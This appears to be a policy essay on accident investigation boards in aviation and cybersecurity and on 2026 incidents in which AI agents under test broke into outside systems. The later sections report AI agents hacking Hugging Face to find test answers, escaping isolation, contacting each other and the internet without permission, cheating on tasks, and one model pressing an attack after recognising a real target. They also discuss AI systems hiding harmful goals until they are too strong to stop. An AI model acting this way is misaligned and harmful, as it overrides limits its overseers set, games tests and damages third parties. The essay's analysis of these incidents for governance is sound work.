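On 16 December 1960 two airliners collided over New York City, killing 134 people in the air and on the ground. One plane had lost one of its two navigation radios. Its crew had told the airline but not the air traffic controllers, and they flew at high speed past the point where they should have circled and waited. In 1961 the FAA addressed both mistakes by ordering pilots to report such failures to controllers at once and setting a speed limit for planes flying low near airports.

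Fiebig (2019), in *Moving Fast and Breaking Things*, treats the 1960 mid-air collision over New York as a turning point because it resembled the one over the Grand Canyon four years earlier. He credits the later improvement in air safety to public analysis of causes, followed by mandatory rules. He attributes the analysis to the FAA, but a separate body, the Civil Aeronautics Board, ran the formal investigation. The separation matters because investigators may have to criticise the regulator.

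The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) now does this job in the United States. Its investigators take charge of the wreckage and flight recorders and can subpoena testimony and evidence. They ask the airline, the manufacturer and the unions to contribute experts, since few outsiders know the aircraft as well, but they exclude lawyers and insurers.

Under international rules, the only purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame. American law also keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so a company has less to fear from a frank report. Victims can still sue, but they must prove their case with other evidence.

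The NTSB publishes a probable cause and recommendations, but it can't make rules, as the FAA can. The transportation secretary must respond within 90 days to each recommendation made to the department and explain any refusal. By the NTSB's own count, recipients adopt more than 80 percent of its recommendations, though adoption can take years. After a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in 1996, killing 230 people, the NTSB recommended filling the empty space in airliners' fuel tanks with a gas that doesn't burn. The FAA first thought this too expensive and didn't issue a rule until 2008.

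This system also took decades to build. Herr (2024) told a Senate committee that the first American body for investigating air accidents dates from the 1920s and that its present form emerged only in the 1970s, after fights over its membership, size and independence.

The NTSB still depends on others to act on its recommendations. In March 2025, six weeks after the collision near Washington that killed 67 people, it recommended closing a helicopter route that crossed the path of landing planes, and the FAA did so within days. Changes that needed a new law stalled. The House and the Senate had competing bills (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*), and in July 2026 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, urged Congress to end a standoff that had lasted for months (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*). The victims' families were still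 asking for a law on 17 November (Rose, 2026, *Families push more air safety measures as FAA grapples with system improvements*). So even a visible catastrophe and a respected board together may not be enough to get a bill through Congress.

### Reporting near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from the controllers. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. They reported it to their airline, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

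The FAA responded with a confidential reporting system open to pilots, controllers and others. Many pilots didn't trust an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has collected the reports since 1976 and removes names before sharing them. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

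People have sent in roughly two million reports. A single report can reveal a confusing chart or instruction before anyone dies. But the reports can't show how common a danger is, because reporting is voluntary and pilots who want protection from a penalty have an added reason to file.

Collecting warnings doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on them. After the 2025 collision, the NTSB searched existing records and found that planes and helicopters had come close to each other near the same airport 15,214 times in a little over three years. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA could have done the same search before the crash.

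*That Was Close!*, a 2018 article by Steven Bellovin, Adam Shostack and three colleagues, proposed a similar system for computer security that would reward companies for reporting attacks that nearly succeeded. The hardest part may be deciding what counts. A thief who tries a leaked password and is stopped by a second login check has caused a near miss of a kind, but large companies block such attempts all day. A useful system would have to be limited to narrower cases, such as attacks that got past several defences before the last one stopped them.

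### Copying the model

Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, had already suggested a "Major Cyberincident Investigations Board" in 2012. Robert Knake, Adam Shostack and Tarah Wheeler developed the idea in *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, a 2021 report from Harvard based on a workshop with more than 70 experts. They concluded that companies' own investigations can't replace independent ones and that companies are unlikely to cooperate fully unless required to. They also wanted investigators to identify which security products had failed, keep fact-finding separate from assigning fault, and collect reports of near misses.

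Fiebig proposes a more radical plan: discard the existing security standards and start an international rulebook from nothing, adding a rule only when an investigation showed that it would have prevented an incident. He points out that Equifax held a widely recognised security certificate when hackers breached it in 2017. An employee had forgotten to install a patch, and no monitoring system raised the alarm. Fiebig suspects that having so many overlapping standards makes it easy for a company to believe it is doing enough while missing the one measure that matters.

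The shipping company Maersk is an example of what a public investigation might have added. In 2017 the NotPetya program entered through Maersk's Kyiv office and spread across its worldwide network, costing the company between $200 million and $300 million. Maersk recovered its central login system only because a power cut had taken one office offline before the attack. Dividing the network by country would probably have confined the damage to Ukraine. Fiebig assumes that Maersk has since learned this, but other companies with undivided networks could not read a full account of how Maersk rebuilt its network.

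One objection to a board is that there are too many incidents. Fiebig proposes that national response teams investigate most of them and pass the results to an international body, which would handle those that crossed borders. The NTSB deals with more than a thousand civil aviation accidents a year, most of them in small private planes, and gives the simpler ones a short investigation. A board could take a similar approach to ransomware, about which the FBI received 3,611 complaints in 2025, by looking briefly at many attacks and closely at a few. No board could do that with all of the million complaints the FBI received about online crime.

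Deliberate attacks are a more serious difficulty. When the authorities conclude that someone probably crashed a plane on purpose, the NTSB gives up its lead to the FBI, as it did after September 11. Most incidents a cyber board would study are deliberate, so most of its cases would be the kind that air accident investigators hand over. Police may want to keep evidence secret while they look for the culprits, and intelligence agencies may not want to reveal how they identified them. A published report can also help future attackers. Aviation offers a partial answer, since the NTSB may publish a transcript of what pilots said in the cockpit but not the recording. A cyber board could similarly publish why a defence failed and leave out the plan of the network.

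Companies also have weaker incentives to prevent breaches than airlines have to prevent crashes. Passengers who fear a crash can choose another airline, and the FAA can ban an unsafe one from American airports. Equifax sells credit reports to banks, so most of the people whose records it lost were not customers who could leave. Fiebig therefore proposes fines that start low and double each time a company breaks the rulebook again. If the first fine were 0.1 percent of annual revenue, the seventh would be 6.4 percent. If the rulebook did not yet cover a company's failure, the company would pay no fine, and the case would lead to a new rule.

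But Fiebig would let the same response teams investigate incidents and impose the fines. This gives up the separation between investigation and blame that makes people in aviation willing to talk. A company that expected its fourth fine would have good reason to tell investigators as little as possible. Fiebig presents the plan as a vision that needs more research, including on how companies would react to the fines.

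### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States tried a much weaker version. President Biden's executive order of May 2021 created the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose first 15 members joined in February 2022. They were senior officials and experts from private companies, and all kept their other jobs. The order required the board to review the SolarWinds hack first, but officials assigned it another subject and it never reviewed SolarWinds.

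| Subject | Published | Main finding | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log4j, a free program with a severe flaw | July 2022 | No known major attack on critical infrastructure, but the flaw would remain in use for a decade or longer | 19 |
| Lapsus$, a gang that included teenagers | August 2023 | Simple tricks defeated the login checks of large companies | 10 |
| Chinese break-in to Microsoft's email service | April 2024 | A series of avoidable errors by Microsoft | 25 |

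The Log4j review was close to a study of a near miss. The Lapsus$ review covered a series of attacks, many of which involved taking over victims' phone numbers to receive their login codes. The FCC adopted rules against such takeovers three months after the board published the review, but it had proposed them in 2021, so they can't have originated with the review.

The Microsoft review had the clearest effect. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. They had obtained a signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's systems use to prove that a login is genuine, and used it to forge logins. Microsoft should have retired the key, which dated from 2016. But the company had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after the procedure contributed to a large outage, and had not yet built a system to replace them automatically.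 A second error let the key, which was meant for personal accounts, open government ones. The State Department discovered the intrusion, partly because it had paid extra for more detailed records of account activity.

The board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and wrote that the company had "failed to detect the compromise of its cryptographic crown jewels on its own" (quoted in Rosenzweig 2026, *Quo iisti CSRB?*). It also caught a mistake in Microsoft's published account. In September 2023 Microsoft had said the hackers probably got the key from a file saved when a computer crashed. Microsoft later found no evidence for this but did not correct the statement until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. Without the correction, other companies would have kept drawing lessons from an unsupported theory.

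In May 2024 Microsoft's chief executive told employees to put security ahead of new features when the two conflicted, much as Bill Gates had in 2002, and the company tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. In June its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every problem the board had described. Microsoft had started its security programme the previous November, and Russian hackers broke into its executives' email soon afterwards, so the board wasn't the only reason for these changes, but it probably made the programme broader and more urgent.

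Microsoft cooperated voluntarily, and the board could not have forced it to. Hanson (2026), in Newsweek's *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, lists further limits. Only the president, the homeland security secretary or the head of CISA could assign the board an incident. The board never reviewed an accidental outage, though its charter would have allowed it to, since the definition of a significant incident depended on the harm, not on whether there was an attack.

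The Department of Homeland Security's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have given the board a permanent legal basis within the department. The department also wanted the board to have limited subpoena power. At a Senate hearing on the board's future in January 2024, a representative of technology companies warned that subpoenas could damage voluntary cooperation (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024). Congress did not pass the bill, so a president could end the board without a vote in Congress.

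In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the board's members while they were reviewing Salt Typhoon, the Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies. ExecutiveGov reports that the administration said it wanted to cut costs and focus more on national security. The second reason is hard to reconcile with stopping an inquiry into foreign spies who had targeted a presidential campaign. By late November 2026 the department had not announced any new members.

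### Conflicts of interest

Some of the board's critics had concerns other than saving money or protecting a company. In 2025 Representative Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican who now chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked the department to review the board's structure before appointing anyone new. Hanson reports his complaint that there was "currently no accountability mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest".

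The concern about conflicts of interest was reasonable, because the deputy chair, Heather Adkins, worked for Google, which competes with Microsoft for government email contracts. She stepped aside for the Microsoft review, and another member took her place. But Google still benefited, and soon afterwards it cited the findings to promote its own office software as safer. A company may also hesitate to show its weaknesses to a board that includes its competitors' employees.

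Government members can have conflicts of interest too. A full review of SolarWinds would have had to cover why federal agencies did not notice the hackers for months, and some of the board's members came from the agencies responsible for detecting them. Nobody has shown that this is why the review didn't take place.

The NTSB largely avoids these problems by employing full-time investigators and limiting what industry experts may do. A cyber board could do the same, but good security engineers are expensive, and the government would have to compete with technology companies to hire them. Dismissing every member removed the conflicts of interest but also left the board without investigators.

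### Australia's board and the American bills

Australia created its Cyber Incident Review Board by statute, in the Cyber Security Act 2024. The board can review an incident only after the immediate response is over, and the minister must approve the terms of each review. It can't assign blame, and the law restricts how information that companies give it can be used in later proceedings. The board publishes a version of each report without sensitive details and gives the government a fuller one.

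Australia's board can also order companies to produce documents if they refuse a request. The penalty for ignoring an order is only about A$100,000, which a large company facing a lawsuit might prefer to pay. Australia also faces the question of conflicts of interest, because the board's first chair was the head of security at Telstra, the country's largest telephone company.

US Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations in September 2026. Its design closely follows the NTSB's, as the table shows. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes the board as a response to intrusions by AI agents. The board would review those that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. That description would exclude an ordinary ransomware attack on a shop and the failed router at the FAA.

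| | NTSB | US Cyber Safety Review Board | Australia's board | Markey's proposed board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Law | Executive order | Law | Law |
| Members | Five, confirmed by the Senate | Up to 20, part-time | Chair and up to six, appointed by the minister | Five, confirmed by the Senate |
| Power to compel evidence | Yes | No | Documents | Yes |
| Near misses | Serious ones | Possible, but no formal system | Possible, but no formal system | Yes, those "narrowly averted" |
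| Assigns legal fault | No | No | No | No |
| December 2026 | Active | No members | In force | In committee |

Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 17 November, four days after the FAA halted flights nationwide. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) links the bill to that month's outages. According to the bill's official title, its board would "determine root causes and develop recommendations to prevent similar incidents".

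The two bills differ most clearly on independence. Luttrell and Torres would put their board inside CISA, where it could use the agency's staff and contacts. But CISA advises companies on security and helps defend federal networks, so the board might have to examine its own agency's mistakes. Markey's board would coordinate with the commerce secretary, but its members would have fixed five-year terms, and no more than three could belong to one party. Even these rules offer limited protection, since President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice chair in May 2025.

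The subpoena power in Markey's bill would remove the old board's greatest weakness. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators on 2 December that the contractor L3Harris had refused to hand over its logs from the November flight halt, The Straits Times reported. A board that could only request such logs might not get them either. The ROOT CAUSE Act has the advantage of sponsors from both parties. Robert Silvers, who chaired the old board, told Newsweek that the act would require reviews by law and that many people in the field hoped the next Congress would take it up. Both bills were still in committee in late November and will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January, so any further action will fall to the next Congress.

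Some people who are wary of regulation also support a board. Paul Rosenzweig, who argued in 2012 that ordinary cybercrime doesn't justify regulating companies, now regrets that nobody independent can say whether the November failures had anything in common. These positions are compatible because a board that publishes the causes of failures places little burden on anyone else, and its findings could show that a proposed rule is unnecessary.

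### Creating attention

An investigation board usually relies on public attention that already exists. Reporters attend the NTSB's hearings because a plane has crashed. A standing board can at least use that attention better than an inquiry set up afterwards, because it can start at once and issue urgent recommendations while people still care. The September 11 commission, set up after the attacks, reported too late to shape the main laws.

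The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents but cannot make rules, tried to draw attention to explosions of fine dust from sugar, wood or metal, which usually kill a few workers at a time. In 2006 the board counted 281 dust fires and explosions over 25 years, which had killed 119 people and injured 718. It asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, for a national standard. Fourteen months later a dust explosion at a sugar refinery in Georgia killed 14 people. OSHA began work on a rule in 2009 but dropped it in 2017, so neither the board's count nor the catastrophe that followed produced the standard.

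The Microsoft review is the best evidence that an investigation board can prompt a response without a catastrophe. The break-in had stopped no services and injured nobody, and most of the public had probably forgotten it by the time the board published its findings nine months later. The findings put Microsoft back in the news and led to its president testifying before Congress. It helped that the victims were senior officials and that the board could name a single famous company. The reviews of Log4j and Lapsus$, which spread responsibility over many organisations, drew a much weaker response.

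Calling a company's security culture inadequate isn't a legal finding of fault, but it sounds like blame, which is part of what made the Microsoft review news. After seeing what happened to Microsoft, the next company might cooperate less, especially if the board can't issue subpoenas. A gentler board would learn more from companies but might find that nobody reads its reports. Air accident investigators feel this tension less because crashes get publicity anyway.

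Specialists may not need the publicity that a catastrophe brings. If a board had studied break-ins that began with stolen logins as a series, it could have shown suppliers like Change Healthcare years in advance that a password alone was not enough. Some suppliers would have acted on that finding, but making the rest act would still have required someone with the authority to turn it into a rule, as the FAA did in 1961.

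## Do incidents caused by AI systems follow the same pattern?

Senator Ed Markey proposed his investigation board in response to a new kind of incident. In 2026 several AI agents, programs in which an AI model works through a task by itself, got into real computer systems that the agents' developers had not meant them to access. Most were being tested on their hacking skills at the time. The measured damage was small, so these incidents are a good way to check whether governments and companies respond to a visible failure well short of a catastrophe.

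### The intrusions of 2026

The first case to become public was at Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers to a test that OpenAI had set them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came three days later, and on 21 July OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own.

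OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. The security team repaired it and the tests resumed, but the leaders of the response did not know how significant the earlier observations were. Within days the agents were communicating again. The warning from Davis-Besse also did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

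Anthropic, another American developer, then searched its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations, beginning in April. The most serious intrusion reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The model had wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, but Anthropic still thought that it had gone further than it ideally should have. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that provided the tests.

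On 5 August, Meta said its AI model had breached another company during testing. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* counts this as the third such case in recent weeks. Meta blamed an error by its evaluation partner, according to Moon's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (2026). It also compared the case to those at other companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026).

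The Australian case took the longest to become public. On 19 June an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved data that weren't public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after searching billions of past runs. Four weeks later it emailed a public tip-off inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The agency's security team didn't get to the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

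Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the intrusion public in a speech at the United Nations. He said no personal information was believed at that stage to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, adds that three other government systems may have been affected and that Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the late disclosure. His government set up a taskforce and a rapid review.

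The table gives the delays in three of the cases.

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents | Medicare website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion began | 11 July | April, in the earliest case | 19 June |
| Developer recognised it | 20 July | 24 July | By 12 August |
| Victim knew | Week of 13 July | 27 July, if Anthropic could reach them | 11 September |
| Public knew | 16 July | 30 July | 23 September |

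The developers led most of these investigations. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own report on why OpenAI's models behaved as they did. But Johnson points out that developers control the scope, terms and timing of such outside work.

### One disclosure led to others

Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all its cyber tests the same day and had found the three incidents by the next day, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. The two organisations it managed to contact had noticed nothing, so the intrusions might never have been discovered without the search.

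This kind of organisational learning seems rare in ordinary cybersecurity. The listed companies that D'Arcy and Basoglu studied tended to say less after a competitor's breach, whereas Anthropic looked for the same failure and published what it found. It may have done so because it expected silence to look worse if the intrusions came out later, but other developers could still learn from them.

It is too early to know whether the changes will last. OpenAI restricted its agents' internet access and put more computing power into monitoring their reasoning. Anthropic later tested two newer models in a simulation of one of its incidents. They took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at "concerning rates". The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the test is weak evidence of how they would treat a real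 company.

### Were these focusing events?

By Birkland's criteria, the AI intrusions make stronger potential focusing events than a password leak, though still much weaker ones than an airliner crash.

| Criterion | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents | Medicare website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Mostly | No | No |
| Relatively rare | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful, or revealing possible harm | Mostly possible harm | Mostly possible harm | Mostly possible harm |
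| Concentrated on an area or community | One company | Unnamed organisations | One government agency |
| Known to policymakers and public at once | Nearly | Nearly | No |

AI incidents attract attention mainly because they are rare, and that may not last. Password leaks used to be news too, and by August a report of an AI model breaking into a company during a test was already the third such story in about two weeks. For now, though, each case is what Slovic called a signal, an event that alarms people mainly because of what it suggests about the future.

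The Medicare case does not meet the criterion of simultaneous discovery, because OpenAI knew about the intrusion for six weeks before the public did. The tabled emails also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce it before they were ready.

### Why did bills follow so quickly?

Markey's bill appeared about nine weeks after OpenAI's first announcement. The bill became public within a day or so of the Medicare case, so that case is very unlikely to have prompted it.

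The contrast with larger data breaches is smaller than it seems. Legislators also introduced bills after the ChoicePoint and Equifax breaches, in Georgia within days. Bills are easy to introduce, and Congress has rarely been without them after a major breach, but it has often failed to pass them. It had not passed Markey's by early December.

It is still surprising that incidents with so little measured damage led to a bill. Novelty probably helped, since a new technique was the clearest predictor of news coverage in Maschmeyer, Smeets and Makridis's study of hacking operations. The developers were also famous and described the events dramatically. OpenAI (2026) called the Hugging Face intrusion "an unprecedented cyber incident" in its first statement. Markey also had a model to copy, because security researchers had been asking for a board like the NTSB since 2012.

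In Australia, the intrusion strengthened a plan the government already had. Information Age says it gave the Labor government "more fuel" to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. Kingdon described this sequence, in which a proposal already exists when a problem comes along that it can be attached to. There is no text yet, so it isn't clear whether the law will address what went wrong, such as the four weeks between OpenAI's discovery and its email.

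### The warning-shot argument

In debates about AI risk, a "warning shot" is a failure serious enough to notice but limited enough to recover from. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a warning shot "for us and for the world". The hope is that such a failure will lead to regulation before a much worse one happens.

The argument depends on AI systems improving gradually, so that one that can do moderate harm exists before one that can do catastrophic harm. In a 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, said he expected smaller versions of a safety problem to show up first and give developers a reason to fix it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described a bleaker version in a 2025 interview. He said the head of a leading AI company regarded a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl as the better outcome, because it would finally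 make governments regulate. A disaster of that size would itself be a catastrophe, so this version is close to the claim that governments learn only from catastrophes.

Some critics doubt that people would recognise a warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that a fire alarm works because it makes leaving the building socially acceptable. He expected no event to do this for AI because experts would keep disagreeing until very late. Katja Grace replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that people often respond to growing evidence without any alarm. The European Union's cybersecurity laws support her view. The events of 2026 are also some evidence against Yudkowsky's, because the developer itself raised the alarm, though he was mainly concerned with whether people would accept that far more powerful AI was close.

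Others expect people to see the warning and draw the wrong lesson. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, wrote in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022) that even COVID-19 had not led governments to stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. An American executive order restricted federal funding for such research in May 2025, so the response may only have been delayed.

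In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign, and people interpreted the event very differently. Senator Chris Murphy called for urgent regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence were manipulating him.

The developers also explain the 2026 incidents differently. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion largely to misaligned models, which pursued goals their developers did not intend. OpenAI's agents cheated and rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure. Fixing misalignment requires changes in training, while fixing an operational failure requires better-sealed tests. Both explanations may be right, since OpenAI's agents broke out of isolation and Claude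 used a connection that someone had left open. But one Claude model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, and better-sealed tests would not correct that behaviour.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, asked in a 2024 essay whether developers would stop using an AI that they had caught trying to escape. He feared that they might not, because the evidence would be open to other explanations and their competitors would carry on. OpenAI's response was somewhere between stopping and continuing. It locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed some training, but it was also preparing a highly capable new model, Astra.

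Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that an AI with harmful goals that understood its situation would have a reason to behave well until it was too strong to stop. The agents at Hugging Face were mostly trying to pass a test, so the fact that they were caught is little reassurance that a system hiding harmful goals would be caught too.

### What developers have to report

Laws required reporting of AI incidents before the intrusions, and no AI catastrophe had preceded those laws. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021. California's SB 53 followed the governor's 2024 veto of a stricter bill and a report by experts he had appointed.

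Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". These are incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights. A voluntary code sets deadlines for reporting, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, but Meta refused. The Commission could not impose fines under this part of the Act until 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion. Separate reporting duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due to take effect the same month, but in late 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most systems.

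California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymized yearly summary, which will help specialists more than it will raise public attention. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline.

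These definitions fit the 2026 intrusions badly. Nobody died, no infrastructure failed, and lawyers could argue over whether the agents at Hugging Face deceived OpenAI or merely evaded its controls. The AI Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Like many breach laws, both sets of rules apply mainly to harm that has already happened.

### A proposal modelled on nuclear power and aviation

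Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed a stricter system for the United States. It has three phases:

1. **Preparation.** Before releasing a frontier model, a developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model poses no such threat. Any later event that weakens a claim in this document counts as an incident.
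2. **Rapid response.** The developer tells a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency coordinates containment if necessary.
3. **Stronger defences.** The agency investigates the cause, with access to the model and the developer's documents. It can then order all relevant developers to change their procedures.

Ortega's definition of an incident deliberately includes near misses. In 2024 a nuclear operator had to tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that a containment facility had been out of action for eight hours, even though no accident was under way. By that standard, OpenAI would have had to report its agents' unauthorised internet access in May, more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face, if the staff who saw it had understood what it meant.

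In the Medicare case, a 24-hour rule would have brought the warning about four weeks earlier. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the intrusion, because the 24 hours start only at discovery.

However, the proposal would have missed the main incidents of 2026 because it covers only models that a developer has released to the public. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write national security cases for internal use too, and the Hugging Face intrusion is a strong argument for requiring this. A developer could also avoid reports by claiming very little in its case, so Ortega suggests that the agency might review the case first.

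Rules from aviation are less certain to transfer. An in-flight fire is easy to identify, but deciding whether an event "weakens" a claim takes judgement, and Ortega does not specify the standard of evidence. The agency could also impose changes, which the NTSB cannot, so recommendations would no longer stall as they did after the Washington collision. However, developers might be less frank with investigators who could give them orders.

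### Where the comparison with cybersecurity fails

In both cybersecurity and AI, victims often don't notice an intrusion, and the company that knows most about it has reasons to disclose little. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* notes that the cases raise familiar questions about liability and disclosure standards.

The causes of AI incidents are much easier to trace than those of a credential leak. OpenAI could find an intrusion nearly two months old because it had kept records of what its agents did, often including their reasoning, whereas nobody can search a thief's records. Learning from an incident at a large AI developer therefore depends mainly on whether the company searches its records and how soon it tells anyone what it finds. A few companies also run most of the leading models, so a regulator would have far fewer organisations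 to watch than the millions that store passwords.

This advantage may be temporary. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to be similarly capable soon. When anyone can run such a model on their own machines, no developer will hold the records, and an intrusion may be as hard to trace as any other anonymous attack.

Delay may also be more dangerous with AI. Password leaks probably changed little during the years the EU took to pass its first network security directive. But by the time a legislature has acted on the Hugging Face intrusion, developers will be testing more capable agents, whose most serious flaws may differ from those investigators found in 2026.
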